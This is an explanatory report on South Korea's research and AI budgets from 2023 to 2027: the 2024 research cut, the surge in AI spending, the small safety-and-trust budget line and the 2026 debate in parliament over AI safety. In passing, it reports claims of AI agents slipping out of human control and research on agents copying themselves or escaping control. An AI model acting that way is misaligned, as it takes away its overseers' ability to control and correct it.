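# South Korea's 2024 research budget cut, its AI spending surge and the money for AI safety

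## How South Korea funds research, and the budget from 2023 to 2027

South Korea's central government will spend 39.4 trillion won on research and development in 2027, through some thirty ministries and agencies. This national research budget had grown for more than three decades before the government cut it from 31.1 trillion won in 2023 to 26.5 trillion in 2024. It passed its 2023 level in 2026. Over the same years the government began to spend heavily on artificial intelligence, mostly on computing and a Korean-made frontier model. In November 2024 it also opened the AI Safety Institute, a state body that evaluates AI risks. The Ministry of Science and ICT (the science ministry) coordinates the research budget across government, runs the largest share of it, and holds more than half of what the government labels as AI spending. The ministry classifies about 0.3% of its proposed AI budget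 for 2027 as spending on safety and trust.

A trillion won is about $750 million at the exchange rate in The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026), so the 2027 research budget is roughly $30 billion.

### The yearly cycle

South Korea's fiscal year is the calendar year, and work on its research budget starts fourteen months before the year begins. The current text of the Framework Act on Science and Technology sets the deadlines (법제처, *과학기술기본법*, 2026). By 31 October, each ministry submits its research priorities for the year after next, along with plans for any new programme that costs at least 100 billion won, with at least 50 billion of that from the state. Medium-term plans follow by 31 January. By 15 March, the science ministry announces the spending priorities for the next year's research budget. In March 2026 the priority was AI, according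 to The Korea Times' *AI-driven innovation at forefront in 2027 gov't R&D policy vision* (2026). The ministries then submit their budget requests by 31 May.

Outside experts review the programmes in May. The Asia Business Daily's *R&D Budget Overhaul Begins* reported that the 2026 review involved 166 experts from companies, universities and research institutes, with one week of briefings to cover 32 ministries and agencies. The experts consider whether a technology is worth developing, whether it needs state support and whether the sum is right. The science ministry then draws up an allocation. The National Science and Technology Advisory Council, which the president chairs, votes on it, and the ministry sends the result to the budget office by 30 June.

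The Framework Act requires the budget office to build that result into the next year's budget, except in special cases such as a change in the overall size of government spending. This exception is wide enough for a government to depart legally from the June plan if it decides to spend less in total.

The June plan covers only what Korean officials call "major" research programmes, worth 33.8 trillion of the 39.5 trillion won in the 2027 proposal, according to 정 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 내년 정부 R&D 예산 39조5000억, 올해보다 11.2%↑*, a report on the news site iNews24. The budget office allocates the rest, including research in the humanities and social sciences. That office was part of the finance ministry until the government of Lee Jae-myung, who became president in June 2025, made it a separate body under the prime minister. Lee's government also raised the science minister to deputy prime minister.

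Individual programmes can shrink even in a year of growth. The news site DigitalToday reported in April 2026 that the government had set ministries a benchmark for 2027 of cutting 15% from discretionary spending and 10% from mandatory spending, so that it could move the savings to its priorities. All the savings from research went back into other research.

The cabinet approves the budget proposal around the start of September (on 1 September in 2026) and sends it to the National Assembly, the country's parliament. Under Article 54 of the *Constitution of the Republic of Korea*, the Assembly must vote on it at least 30 days before the fiscal year begins, so by 2 December.

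The annual audit comes first, in October, when the Assembly's committees question ministries and public bodies about how they have operated. The committees do not vote on money at the audit, but lawmakers use it to extract figures that ministries do not otherwise publish. The committee that oversees the science ministry also oversees broadcasting, and it spent a day of the 2025 audit on the public broadcaster KBS, according to The Asia Business Daily's *2025 National Audit Review*.

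The budget committee takes over in November. In 2025 it held a public hearing on the 5th, followed by several days of questions to ministers, according to the timetable in The Asia Business Daily's *Ruling and Opposition Parties Agree on Next Year's Budget Review Schedule*. Its subcommittee, which settles the detailed changes, began on the 17th. The Assembly used to miss the December deadline nearly every year. Since a 2014 reform, the bill goes to the full chamber automatically if the committees have not finished, and the vote on 2 December 2026 was the fourth to meet the deadline since then. The result was 181 to 34 with 36 abstentions, according to 조 (2026), *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실 심사'*. During its review the Assembly cut 6.2 trillion won from the proposal and added 10.3 trillion.

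A committee's support for a research item does not guarantee the money. In late 2026 the science committee voted to add 118.7 billion won for salaries at government research institutes, enough for a 10% rise. The budget office objected when the item reached the budget committee, and the institutes' staff got the same 3.9% rise as the rest of the public sector. This account comes from 정 (2026), *과기인 처우개선 청와대의 '약속', 연구 현장엔 '실망과 좌절'만*, which draws on a statement by the researchers' union.

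Supplementary budgets, which the Assembly passes during the year, add spending to a budget already in force. They make comparisons harder because officials can measure growth from the original budget or from the enlarged one. The education ministry's release for 2027, 교육부 (2026), does both. Its proposed 117.6 trillion won is 10.6% more than the original 2026 budget of 106.4 trillion and 5.8% more than the enlarged budget of 111.2 trillion. Some mismatches between sources are probably errors. By the science ministry's own totals, its whole budget rises 24.5% from the enlarged 2026 budget, but Money Today's *'AI Budget Plan' Drafted by Government*, a machine-translated article, gives 18.5% for the same comparison.

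### From the budget to a laboratory

Each ministry runs research programmes in its own field. The 2026 proposal gave the science ministry 11.8 trillion won of the 35.3 trillion research budget, the industry ministry 6.2 trillion and the health ministry 1.1 trillion. Research is only about half of the science ministry's spending. *韓国李政権の科学技術政策* (2026), a survey of Korean science policy by the Japan Science and Technology Agency, puts the ministry's whole 2026 budget at 23.8 trillion won and the research part at about 11.9 trillion. The rest pays for things like equipment, networks and services.

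The ministry leaves the choice of most projects to agencies, two of which cover the fields relevant to this report. The National Research Foundation handles basic research and most of the science programmes, largely at universities. The Institute for Information and Communications Technology Planning and Evaluation (IITP) handles digital research, including most AI programmes. According to the Japanese survey, the ministry's 2026 plan for its research programmes allots 6.4 trillion won to science, including 2.8 trillion for basic research, and 1.7 trillion to digital research. About 1 trillion won of the digital money goes to developing technology and 308 billion to training people.

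A grant usually begins with a call for proposals from one of these agencies. Teams apply through their university, institute or company, and reviewers score the applications. The agency then signs an agreement with the winning team's institution, which receives the money and uses it to pay for the team's salaries, students and equipment. IITP's calls tend to specify the problem, while the foundation's basic research grants give researchers more choice of problem. A researcher studying why image classifiers fail could plausibly get money from either.

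Grants often run for several years, but the Assembly approves funding one year at a time, so an ordinary grant depends on the next budget. For unusually ambitious projects, the Framework Act lets the government request several years' funding at once. Basic research grants have typically lasted one to three years, and the government now wants them to last three to five.

The Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), which houses the AI Safety Institute, is a government-funded laboratory that does research with its own staff. Such laboratories get a direct contribution from the state, which the science ministry settles as part of its June plan. They have also had to win outside projects to cover part of their research costs and even their wages, under a "project-based system" that the government intends to phase out by 2030. A budget cut can therefore reduce both ETRI's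 direct contribution and the funding for the projects it competes for.

### The national research budget, 2023 to 2027

The enacted totals up to 2026 in the table below come from the Japanese survey. The 2026 proposal comes from *2026년도 정부 R&D 주요 예산(안) 발표*, a digest of the science ministry's announcement. *내년 정부 연구개발(R&D) 예산, 39조4000억 확정* (정, 2026) covers the 2027 vote and reports that the Assembly cut about 75 billion won from the proposal.

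| Budget year | Status | Total (trillion won) | Change on previous enacted budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Enacted | 31.1 | |
| 2024 | Enacted | 26.5 | −14.8% |
| 2025 | Enacted | 29.6 | +11.5% |
| 2026 | Proposed | 35.3 | +19.3% |
| 2026 | Enacted | 35.5 | +19.9% |
| 2027 | Proposed | 39.5 | +11.2% |
| 2027 | Enacted | 39.4 | +11.0% |

The size of the 2024 cut is uncertain. The table shows a fall from 31.1 to 26.5 trillion won, or 14.8%, but the digest of the ministry's 2026 announcement gives 9.4%, which implies a 2023 total of about 29.3 trillion won. The most likely explanation is that the government stopped counting about 1.8 trillion won of programmes as research and also removed them from the 2023 figure before comparing the two years.

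Whether the research budget has caught up with its long-term trend depends on which 2023 figure is used as the base. The budget grew by an average of 7.2% a year over the past two decades. At that rate, it would have grown from 31.1 trillion won in 2023 to about 41 trillion in 2027, which is more than the enacted budget. Starting from 29.3 trillion, it would have reached a little under 39 trillion, slightly less than the enacted budget. Either way, research funding has not kept pace with other government spending recently. Its share of the total budget fell from about 4.9% in 2026 to about 4.8% in 2027, when the government had hoped it would reach 5%.

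### Why the research budget and the AI budget overlap

The government counts research spending and AI spending separately, the first by type of activity and the second by subject, so AI spending is not a part of the research budget.

In the 2027 proposal, the government's AI budget is much larger than the AI part of its research budget. The science ministry's AI budget is 9.4 trillion won, which according to Money Today is 57% of all government AI spending, so the total is about 16.5 trillion. The research budget for all ministries lists only 4.1 trillion won under AI (4.0 trillion after the December vote), so at least 5.3 trillion won of the science ministry's AI money lies outside that heading. Some of it may be research that the government files under semiconductors or robotics, but most of it is probably not research. The largest item is 3.85 trillion won to buy 10,000 advanced Nvidia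 processors, as 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, reports, and another 250 billion won pays for a public chatbot service.

About 35 trillion won of the research budget is not labelled as AI spending, because it funds fusion, drug development, weapons and other fields.

The same pattern held on a smaller scale in 2026, with 5.1 trillion won in the ministry's AI budget and 2.4 trillion for AI in the research budget. Adding the two budgets would count some money twice, and a rise in one is weak evidence of a rise in the other. An IITP grant for work on AI safety would normally count in both. A foundation grant to a mathematician who studies the reliability of neural networks might appear only in the research budget, without an AI label.

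### "AI safety" and "trustworthy AI" in Korean policy

Korean policy documents use these two terms loosely, and often interchangeably with "AI ethics" or "responsible AI". The most useful attempt to define them is *AI 안전의 개념과 범위*, a paper by 유, 노 and 조 from the Software Policy and Research Institute, a government-backed think tank. 노 and 조 work at the AI Safety Institute. The three write that no agreed definition of AI safety exists, and they base theirs on international standards and on EU, OECD and American usage as of October 2024. Their working definitions have no legal force, but they come from people close to the policy.

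Trustworthy AI is the broadest of the paper's terms and means AI that is lawful, ethical, robust and accountable. The paper also cites the international standard, which defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. This can include qualities such as security, privacy, transparency and even usability.

Safety is one part of trustworthiness, and 유 and colleagues give it two meanings. In the narrow, technical sense, it means that developers remove hazards from a system and build in safeguards so that people can use it without harm. The properties that matter are fairness, explainability, transparency and robustness (the system keeps working under bad inputs or stress). In the broad sense, it means being prepared, technically and institutionally, for whatever harm an AI system may do once people are using it. The broad sense covers misuse, such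 as deepfakes and voice phishing, social effects, such as lost jobs, and the developer's duty to disclose failures and compensate for them. 유 and colleagues note that international discussion has moved towards this broad sense.

In the narrow sense used here, "AI safety" covers only technical work, whether or not the risk is catastrophic. It includes a bias test for hiring software as well as research on whether AI agents could copy themselves or escape control, which the paper lists among the longer-term problems that need early investment.

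A budget for AI safety in the narrow sense would typically fund research on explainability, robustness and methods for testing advanced models. In the broad sense, it would also fund regulation, third-party certification and insurance. The science ministry's budget line for safety and trust draws on both senses, combining safety evaluation and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) with deepfake response and ethics assessment.

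## Three views of what the budgets did for AI safety

In the autumn of 2026, lawmakers began to ask why the safety and trust line was so small. The National Assembly had just received the 2027 budget proposal, and a dispute over the pace of AI had broken out abroad. On 12 September Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, proposed that developers slow their work on the most capable models so that safety measures could catch up. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed with the general direction, as did Elon Musk. 안's *배경훈 부총리 "AI에 필요한 건 '속도조절'이 아니라 '속도책임'"* (2026) reports that South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, rejected the idea in a post four days later.

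In the Korean debate that followed, criticism came from both the governing and opposition parties. The lawmakers who said that safety had fallen behind belong to President Lee Jae-myung's Democratic Party and were criticising his budget. Park Jeong-ha of the opposition People Power Party, which was in government when the state cut research spending in 2024, criticised how ministers had decided on their AI projects.

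### Safety has fallen behind

Lee Ju-hee, a Democratic Party member of the science committee, rebuked the science ministry by asking whether it was only pressing the accelerator on AI, according to the headline of Edaily's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026). She relied on the ministry's own figures, which 박 reported in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (2026). Under the 2027 proposal, the performance and infrastructure line would grow by 116% in a year and the safety and trust line by 36%. The ministry would spend 224 won on performance and infrastructure for every won on safety, up from 36 in 2024.

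These figures show that safety funding has grown. 박 argues that the danger is growing faster, citing continuing cyberattacks that use AI and repeated cases of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) slipping out of human control.

A week earlier, 김 had reported in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (2026) on concerns about the AI Safety Institute raised by Lee Jeong-heon, a party colleague on the same committee. The institute has six people who test models. Lee Jeong-heon argues that it cannot recruit enough specialists, or judge models independently, while it remains part of ETRI. The proposed remedy is to amend the AI Basic Act, the country's framework law on AI, to give the institute legal independence, its own budget and control of its own hiring. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, told 김 that evaluations are becoming important for deciding whether to restrict a model and will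 matter in negotiations over international rules. If so, a weak institute leaves Korea with less influence over those rules as well as less protection.

A third Democratic lawmaker, Lee Hun-gi, compared the AI budget with spending on hacking response. The ministry's 2026 AI budget exceeds 5 trillion won, and its hacking response budget equals 1.6% of that, according to *과기정통부, AI 예산 5조…해킹 대응 예산은 고작 1.6%* (강, 2026).

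Lee Ju-hee's ratio supports the conclusion only if the ministry's safety category includes most of the checking that the state pays for, and only if the need for checking rises with Korean spending on capability. I think the second assumption is weaker. Much of the danger comes from foreign models, which will improve however much Korea spends, and Korea would need evaluators and defences even if it built no models. That is a good reason to spend more on safety, but it also means the ratio is a poor guide to how much more.

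### Capability comes first, and safety grows with it

Bae gave the government's answer in a post on 16 September, calling in the title for "speed responsibility" in place of speed control. Bae granted that AI carries risks that are hard to predict, but argued that a leading country adjusting its speed is entirely different from a country slowing itself down while it is still catching up. In Bae's view, countries with frontier AI will pull away from the rest in industry, economic strength and security, and Korea has no time to spare. Bae said safety has to speed up too, writing that "speed is competitiveness and safety is sustainability" and that the country therefore needs both an accelerator and working brakes. 전자신문's *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지”* (2026) read the post as a formal commitment to accelerate.

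Bae had held both parts of this position for some time. At the October 2025 audit, after a series of large hacking incidents, Bae said that Korea could not become one of the world's top three AI nations without a solid digital safety system, and also promised 200,000 graphics processors by 2030, according to Financial News' *Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyung-hoon* (2025). In July 2026 Bae presented a planned security-focused model for the public sector as a way to reduce dependence on foreign technology, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*.

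President Lee Jae-myung's case is mainly economic. In a budget speech on 2 November 2026, he promised 21.3 trillion won for AI and three "megaprojects" in semiconductors, physical AI such as robotics, and data centres. That is nearly twice the 2026 amount. AsiaOne's *South Korea's Lee vows to make bold AI investment* (2026) presents the spending as a way to raise the country's growth potential.

Supporters of this view disagree about when the safety work should happen. On 1 October, the National AI Strategy Committee, which advises the president, held a seminar on the proposed slowdown, which 서 described in *하정우 부위원장 "안전한 프론티어 AI 역량 확보는 선택 아닌 필수"* (2026). Kim Sung-hoon, chief executive of the Korean model developer Upstage, said that Korea should first reach the level of AI that improves itself, and only then consider safeguards and a slower pace, in line with other countries. A slowdown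 at home would lock in the gap with the big American companies and deepen Korea's dependence on them. The committee's position was closer to Bae's. It wanted to build frontier models while improving verification and control even faster, according to 박 in *국가AI전략위 “AI 속도조절 없다”…역량 키우며 검증·통제 강화 제안* (2026).

김 (2026), in *[AI 속도 논쟁③] "200㎞ 달려도 도로에선 100㎞"…한국 AI, 어디서 브레이크 걸까*, reports that others want to let research run freely and tighten safeguards once a model reaches the market and starts to act on people's behalf. The headline compares this to a car that can do 200 kilometres an hour but keeps to 100 on the road. On this view, a small state budget for safety research is not necessarily neglect, because companies would bear much of the cost when they release a product.

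Kim Sung-hoon's sequence could justify spending little on safety now, but Bae's position could not, since Bae says that safety has to keep up. By that standard, a safety budget line that grows a third as fast as the capability line is evidence against Bae, unless the capability programmes contain safety work that the safety line leaves out.

Bae also argues that having capable AI helps protect against AI threats. On 23 October Bae told the Assembly that defending against AI-aided hacking may require a Korean frontier model as well as specialised security models, according to 이 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프런티어 모델 개발 필요성도 있다"…AI 해킹 대응·부처 협력 강화*. The reasoning is presumably that defenders need a model about as good as the attackers' to find the same flaws first, and that a foreign supplier could refuse to provide one.

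This depends on Korea getting close to the frontier. A model well behind it would give little protection against attackers who use better ones, and the money would have bought neither independence nor security. Independence would also be partial, because the largest item in the ministry's AI budget is a purchase of Nvidia processors. The government also has to fund safety work when it competes with other priorities, which it failed to do in at least one case raised at the October audit.

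### How the money moves matters more than the share

Some of the criticism is about how suddenly funding rises and falls, and has little to do with the ratio of safety to capability spending. Researchers who lived through the 2024 cut want funding they can plan around, while critics of the AI budget say the government is now spending too fast to spend well.

Foreign correspondents raised the link between the cut and AI before the cut took effect, when they questioned the second vice science minister, Park Yun-kyu, about the plan at a forum in Seoul in late 2023. The forum was meant to promote Korea's Digital Bill of Rights, a statement of principles for the humane use of digital technology. The ministry denied that the cut would harm innovation, according to The Korea Times' *Foreign media question Korea’s capability in AI after R&D budget cuts*.

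For a laboratory, when money arrives can matter as much as the total. Suppose a professor has a three-year grant to study why neural networks fail on unusual inputs. If the second year's money falls sharply, the professor may lose a doctoral student or drop an experiment, and a larger grant two years later does not bring the student back. A small field is especially vulnerable because it may have only a handful of groups. Bae has accepted part of this argument. At the 2025 audit, Bae spoke of restoring the research environment and promised to abolish the project-based system at government institutes.

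The complaint about haste concerns the surge in AI spending that followed the 2024 cut. 비즈한국's *Government-led AI Bubble*, a machine-translated article on the 2026 budget, warns of waste because ministries are competing to run similar AI projects and the government exempted 14 projects from feasibility studies.

Park Jeong-ha made a similar point about the planned frontier model project, to which the government would contribute about 5 trillion won and private investors 11 trillion. Park feared that a company with that much capital would hand a monopoly to favoured firms, and asked why the ministry would not release the draft budget it had sent to the budget authorities in May. Bae replied that the budget authorities objected to its release, but that lawmakers could inspect it. 서 reported the exchange of 23 October in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"* (2026).

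Bae also said the ministry had considered giving the work to the two eventual winners of the sovereign model programme. That programme gives each company about 1,000 processors, whereas the frontier project would provide more than 10,000, and the ministry worried about accusations of favouritism. It therefore decided to hold a separate competition and to invest in the project instead of giving a grant, but it had not settled the legal form of the investment. Changing the plan to avoid favouritism is reasonable, but it is late to be choosing the basic structure when the budget is already before parliament.

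Those who hold this view have to show that unstable funding did more damage than low funding. That is hard to show fully for AI safety, because the ministry classified no money as safety and trust spending in 2023. Keeping the budget steady from that year would have left that line at zero.

### The hearing of 6 October 2026

All three arguments came up when the science committee audited the ministry on 6 October. Park Jeong-ha said the sovereign model programme had too little to show for its publicity. Park also repeated talk that it might become an "AI Daejang-dong", a reference to a property scandal in the city where Lee Jae-myung was once mayor. Bae answered that the second round of evaluation had confirmed Korea as the world's third AI power and that many start-ups were taking part. Bae said the third round would aim for models close to the open ones in use worldwide. Bae added that AI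 had advanced faster than the government expected, so Korea also needed a frontier project, partly for cyber security. This account comes from 서 and 안 (2026), in *[2026 국감] "'AI 대장동' 우려에…배경훈 부총리 "독파모 성과 내고 있다"*.

Kim Woo-young, a Democratic lawmaker, brought up Amodei's warning, and Bae called it self-contradictory, according to 이 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈, 아모데이 AI 위험 경고에 "이율배반적"*. Bae presumably meant that Anthropic builds the kind of model Amodei warns about.

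The most concrete exchange on safety, between Lee Ju-hee and Bae, concerned missing 2027 funding for the Korea Internet & Security Agency's new centre for managing vulnerabilities. The ministry and the agency already use AI to look for such weaknesses in important infrastructure and widely used software. The ministry asked for money to run the centre, but the government dropped the request when it ranked its spending priorities, as 안 and 서 reported in *[2026 국감] "AI 해킹 관련 센터 운영 예산 반영 안돼"* (2026).

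Lee Ju-hee argued that companies cannot stop frontier-level attacks by inspecting themselves. The government has identified about 1,200 companies, in fields such as finance, medicine and energy, where a breach would do wide damage, and attackers keep getting into financial firms. Lee Ju-hee wanted the state to use powerful AI to check more companies continuously, chosen by the damage a breach could cause rather than by their size. Bae said the item had been left out because of fiscal conditions and the ministry would try to secure the money if the Assembly took an interest. Bae also promised to bring forward a specialised security model, originally due in July 2027, because a frontier model would take longer. The ministry said it would announce safety measures in December.

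Later that day Park Jeong-ha asked who had decided on the frontier project, which Park said would cost the government 4.6 trillion won. Bae said that he had proposed it, that the president's office and the budget authorities had discussed it, and that it was still at the stage of gathering ideas. Officials had not written minutes for some of the meetings, according to 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의"*.

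Taken together, the two exchanges with Bae are awkward for the government, which was preparing to invest trillions of won in a project with an unsettled design but had turned down running costs for a security centre that already existed. One case cannot show how the government treats safety in general, but it does show that a minister's support for "brakes" is not enough to get them into the budget.

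### Four questions that divide the views

The case for steady funding depends heavily on whether the 2024 cut reached research on trustworthy AI. The ministry's own budget line cannot settle the question, because that line rose from zero in the year the research budget fell. Any damage would have to show up elsewhere, for instance in basic research grants not labelled as AI safety.

Official plans leave open whether capability programmes also pay for safety work. If model developers spend a good part of their state-funded computing on testing and safeguards, Lee Ju-hee's figures understate the safety effort and Bae's position looks much better. The government's AI action plan for 2026 to 2028, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), has twelve strategic areas, including models, computing, talent and defence. None has safety in its title, though several could include it.

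**What counts as safety money?** Lee Hun-gi's percentage implies that the ministry spends about 80 billion won on hacking response in 2026. Judging by its growth rate, the safety and trust line for that year is about 20 billion won, so most of the hacking money must lie outside it. Someone worried about AI-aided attacks would want to count both, while someone worried about agents escaping human control might count only part of the safety and trust line.

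**Could Korea use more safety money well?** Lee Jeong-heon's proposal depends on the institute being able to hire good people if it had the money and freedom. Park Jihwan, who runs the AI reliability company ThinkforBL, told 김 that Korea has state programmes to train people in AI, semiconductors and security, but none with a proper curriculum for specialists in AI reliability. If specialists are that scarce, a sudden budget increase would mostly make employers compete for the same few people. Training more would take several years of dependable funding.

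## Did the 2024 cut reach research on trustworthy AI?

The 2024 cut very probably reached some research on trustworthy AI, because it reduced the budgets of government laboratories and existing university grants. The government planned to cut AI research at its own institutes by more than a quarter. It is unclear how much the field lost, because yearly budgets for the government's grant programmes on explainable and fair AI are not readily available.

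### From Yoon's order to the vote

On 28 June 2023, at a meeting on national finances, President Yoon Suk Yeol told the science minister, Lee Jong-ho, to reconsider state research programmes from scratch. Yoon wanted to root out an "R&D cartel", by which he meant groups protecting their vested interests in research funding. The order was a surprise because Yoon had often stressed the importance of science, according to Park's *Concerns grow over gov't plan to cut R&D budget*. It also came two days before the ministry normally sends its research plan to the budget office. The ministry withdrew its plan and missed the deadline for the first time, according to The Star's *South Korea approves historic cut to R&D budget*.

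The ministry then asked the government institutes to propose smaller budgets. The institutes offered cuts of around 20%, despite their employees' protests. In its first notices, the ministry proposed larger cuts of 29% for ETRI, 28% for two other institutes, and 23% for the Korea Institute of Science and Technology and the aerospace institute. It told KAIST, the leading science university, to expect about 10% less, but none of these figures was final.

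The ministry published its new plan on 22 August. Park (2023) reported in *Gov't criticized for neglecting future growth by slashing R&D budget* that spending on major programmes would fall by 13.9%, from 24.9 trillion won to 21.5 trillion. The Asia Business Daily's *Next Year's National R&D Budget Cut by 3.4 Trillion Won* reported that the ministry consolidated 108 projects, including some it considered subsidies for companies and others that had performed poorly. It also reported that basic research would lose 6.2% and the government institutes 10.8%, and that the ministry would from then on rank projects against each other and restructure the bottom 20% every year.

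A week later, the government proposed a total research budget of 25.9 trillion won, 5.2 trillion less than in 2023. The National Assembly added 621.7 billion won before passing the budget on 21 December, which left a cut of 4.6 trillion, the first in 33 years.

Lee Jong-ho said the government would remove accumulated inefficiencies so that cartels could not take root again, and apologised for not acting sooner. Officials also complained that research money had been divided into small sums for small businesses, and wanted to concentrate it where it would produce results, according to Daum News' *Korean gov't to cut R&D budget by $3.8bn, expand AI, bio spending*. The second vice science minister, Park Yun-kyu, told foreign reporters that strategic fields would keep their support and that the budget would rebound in 2025 and 2026. People familiar with the plan attributed the cut to weak tax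 revenue.

The government had some grounds for a review. Research spending had risen by 52% in four years, from 20.5 trillion won in 2019 to 31.1 trillion in 2023, while total government spending rose by 36%, according to figures in *2023년 정부연구개발사업 부처합동설명회* (2023), a set of official briefing slides. A budget that grows this fast probably includes some weak projects. But the ministry had only eight weeks to find them between Yoon's order and the August plan. The cuts in the first notices to the institutes were also fairly similar in size, which looks more like a savings target than a judgement about individual projects.

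An association of scientists at the government institutes asked the government to stop "persecuting diligent researchers". The institutes' unions feared that most institutes would struggle even to maintain their equipment. *Nature* covered the protests. The Korea Times reported that the journal's editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, said cutting research spending was unusual because science needs a long-term view. Yoon responded to the criticism by promising to increase research spending during his term.

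### Why the cut is both 14.7% and 9.4%

The two percentages are based on the same 2024 budget but different figures for 2023. That budget, 26.54 trillion won, is the government's proposal of 25.92 trillion plus the 0.62 trillion the Assembly added.

- Against the original 2023 budget, the cut is (31.1 − 26.54) ÷ 31.1 = 14.7%.
- Against the recalculated 2023 budget, it is (29.3 − 26.54) ÷ 29.3 = 9.4%.

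The 14.8% in the table of national totals differs only because of rounding.

A change of definition explains the gap. The government applied international standards to its research statistics and moved some spending, including education programmes, from research to general spending. It then lowered the 2023 figure from 31.1 to 29.3 trillion won, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Next Year's R&D Budget 29.7 Trillion Won*. This 1.8 trillion won reduction equals the amount the government said it had moved when it published the 2024 proposal, as reported in the Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT's Budget for Next Year 18.3 Trillion Won*.

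The lower percentage is therefore the better measure of how much research funding fell. Using the same definition of research for both years, the government cut about 2.8 trillion won. Most of the other 1.8 trillion won in the headline cut came from reclassifying programmes so that they no longer counted as research. Some of those programmes may also have lost money, but the research totals would not show it.

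When the budget recovered also depends on which 2023 figure is used as the base. In August 2024 the government proposed 29.7 trillion won for 2025 and presented this as a record, 1.3% above 2023. But the proposal was 4.5% below the original 2023 figure. Two opposition lawmakers, Hwang Jeong-ah and Lee Hae-min, calculated that it was 4.2% below 2023 after inflation.

Spending on "national strategic technologies", which include AI, semiconductors and quantum technology, rose by 300 billion won to 5 trillion won in the year of the cut. The Assembly kept that increase, according to the Asia Business Daily's *National Strategic Technology Budget Increased by 3.4 Trillion Won*. The science ministry's research budget still fell by about 8%, from 9.1 trillion won to 8.4 trillion won, according to the same newspaper's *Next Year's Ministry of Science and ICT Budget*. A project on trustworthy AI may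 have gained or lost money depending on whether officials saw it as strategic technology or ordinary research.

### How the cut reached laboratories

The government's proposal would have cut spending on ongoing projects by about 25%. The National Assembly restored 143 billion won, which reduced the cut to around 10%, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Next Year's National R&D Budget 26.5 Trillion Won*.

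The 143 billion won seems to have covered only the National Research Foundation's basic research grants. The Assembly added 207.8 billion won for basic research in total, made up of this money, 45 billion for teams of postdoctoral researchers, 10 billion for graduate students and 9.8 billion for small creative projects. The published list of additions has no similar item for grants already running at IITP, which funds most AI research. Researchers funded by IITP may have taken a larger cut, or the government may have protected their grants as strategic technology.

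Some projects ended altogether. In 2024 lawmakers reminded the next science minister, Yoo Sang-im, that one of them had been Yoo's own when Yoo was a professor at Seoul National University. The ministry answered that it had to adjust inefficient projects.

Total spending on basic research grants rose in 2024, from 2.59 trillion won to 2.63 trillion, according to *2024년도 과학기술분야 기초연구사업설명회* (2024), the slides from an official briefing for applicants. But the government put the money into new schemes, so researchers who won one of the new awards could be better off than before, while those halfway through an older grant lost money.

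The cut seems to have hurt small grants. The 2026 proposal "restored" a scheme of individual research grants, with about 115 billion won for some 2,000 projects, or roughly 58 million won each. It also increased the number of basic research projects funded by the science ministry by 28.5%, to about 15,800, and their budget by 17.2%, according to *2026년도 정부 R&D 주요 예산(안) 발표*. The government was evidently reversing a move towards fewer and larger grants. That earlier move matters for trustworthy AI because some of the research is theoretical and inexpensive. A statistician who studies when a classifier's confidence is misleading may need only a student and a modest computer.

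The state still awarded new grants for trustworthy AI in 2024. In May, a consortium led by the Korean AI company Saltlux won a new government project to improve the ethics of generative models, according to the Asia Business Daily's *AI Ethics and Safe Use, Saltlux Consortium Takes Responsibility*. Without a count of IITP's calls for proposals in 2023 and 2024, it is impossible to tell whether such grants became rarer.

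The August plan cut the government institutes' combined budget from 2.4 trillion won to 2.1 trillion. 마부뉴스, in *R&D 예산이 삭감됐다는데… 무슨 일이야?*, compared 49 institutes and found that 41 would lose money. The other eight all belonged to the council for economics, the humanities and social sciences, so every scientific institute in the comparison faced a cut, including ETRI. The Assembly later added 38.8 billion won, about 15% of what the August plan had cut, mainly for salaries at institutes with little direct state funding.

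AI research at these institutes faced a much larger cut than their budgets as a whole. Institutes told the lawmaker Park Wan-joo that their AI research funding would fall by about 28%, from 95.2 billion won to 68.4 billion, according to The Korea Times. This is the strongest evidence that the cut reached Korean AI research, but the figures date from the proposal stage and cover all AI research, from speech recognition to robotics. If trustworthy AI kept the same share of the institutes' AI funding, it would also have lost more than a quarter, though managers could have spared it or cut it first.

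**Students' pay.** Korean doctoral students typically live on pay from their supervisors' research projects, so a grant cut can quickly reduce their stipends. A survey by KAIST's graduate student council found that stipends fell by 100,000 won a month (about $75) from March 2024, and that more than half of students struggled with living costs as a result (Times Higher Education, *Korean PhD overwork culture 'getting worse' as research cuts bite*, June 2024).

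The survey covers one university, and struggling students may have been more likely to respond. KAIST is also among the best-funded universities in Korea and faced a smaller cut than the government institutes, so students elsewhere could have fared worse. Academics who spoke to Times Higher Education described overwork, vague contracts and dependence on supervisors as older problems that the cut made worse. The results do not separate out AI students, who may have found it easier than others to leave for industry.

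The Assembly added 178.2 billion won for corporate research, much of it to help pay staff on projects that the government was ending. Robotics start-ups still said in late 2024 that they could not keep their workforce after government support fell, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Government Promised to Foster Advanced Robots, but Investment Shrinks*. Small companies that test AI systems could have had the same problem if they relied on research grants, but the robotics case is not direct evidence that they did.

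### Trustworthy AI before the cut

Korea was funding research on trustworthy AI years before the 2024 cut. In May 2021, several ministries published *신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능 실현 전략*, a national strategy for trustworthy AI. They wrote it after a scandal over Iruda, a Korean chatbot whose developer withdrew it within about a month of launch because it made hateful remarks and raised privacy concerns.

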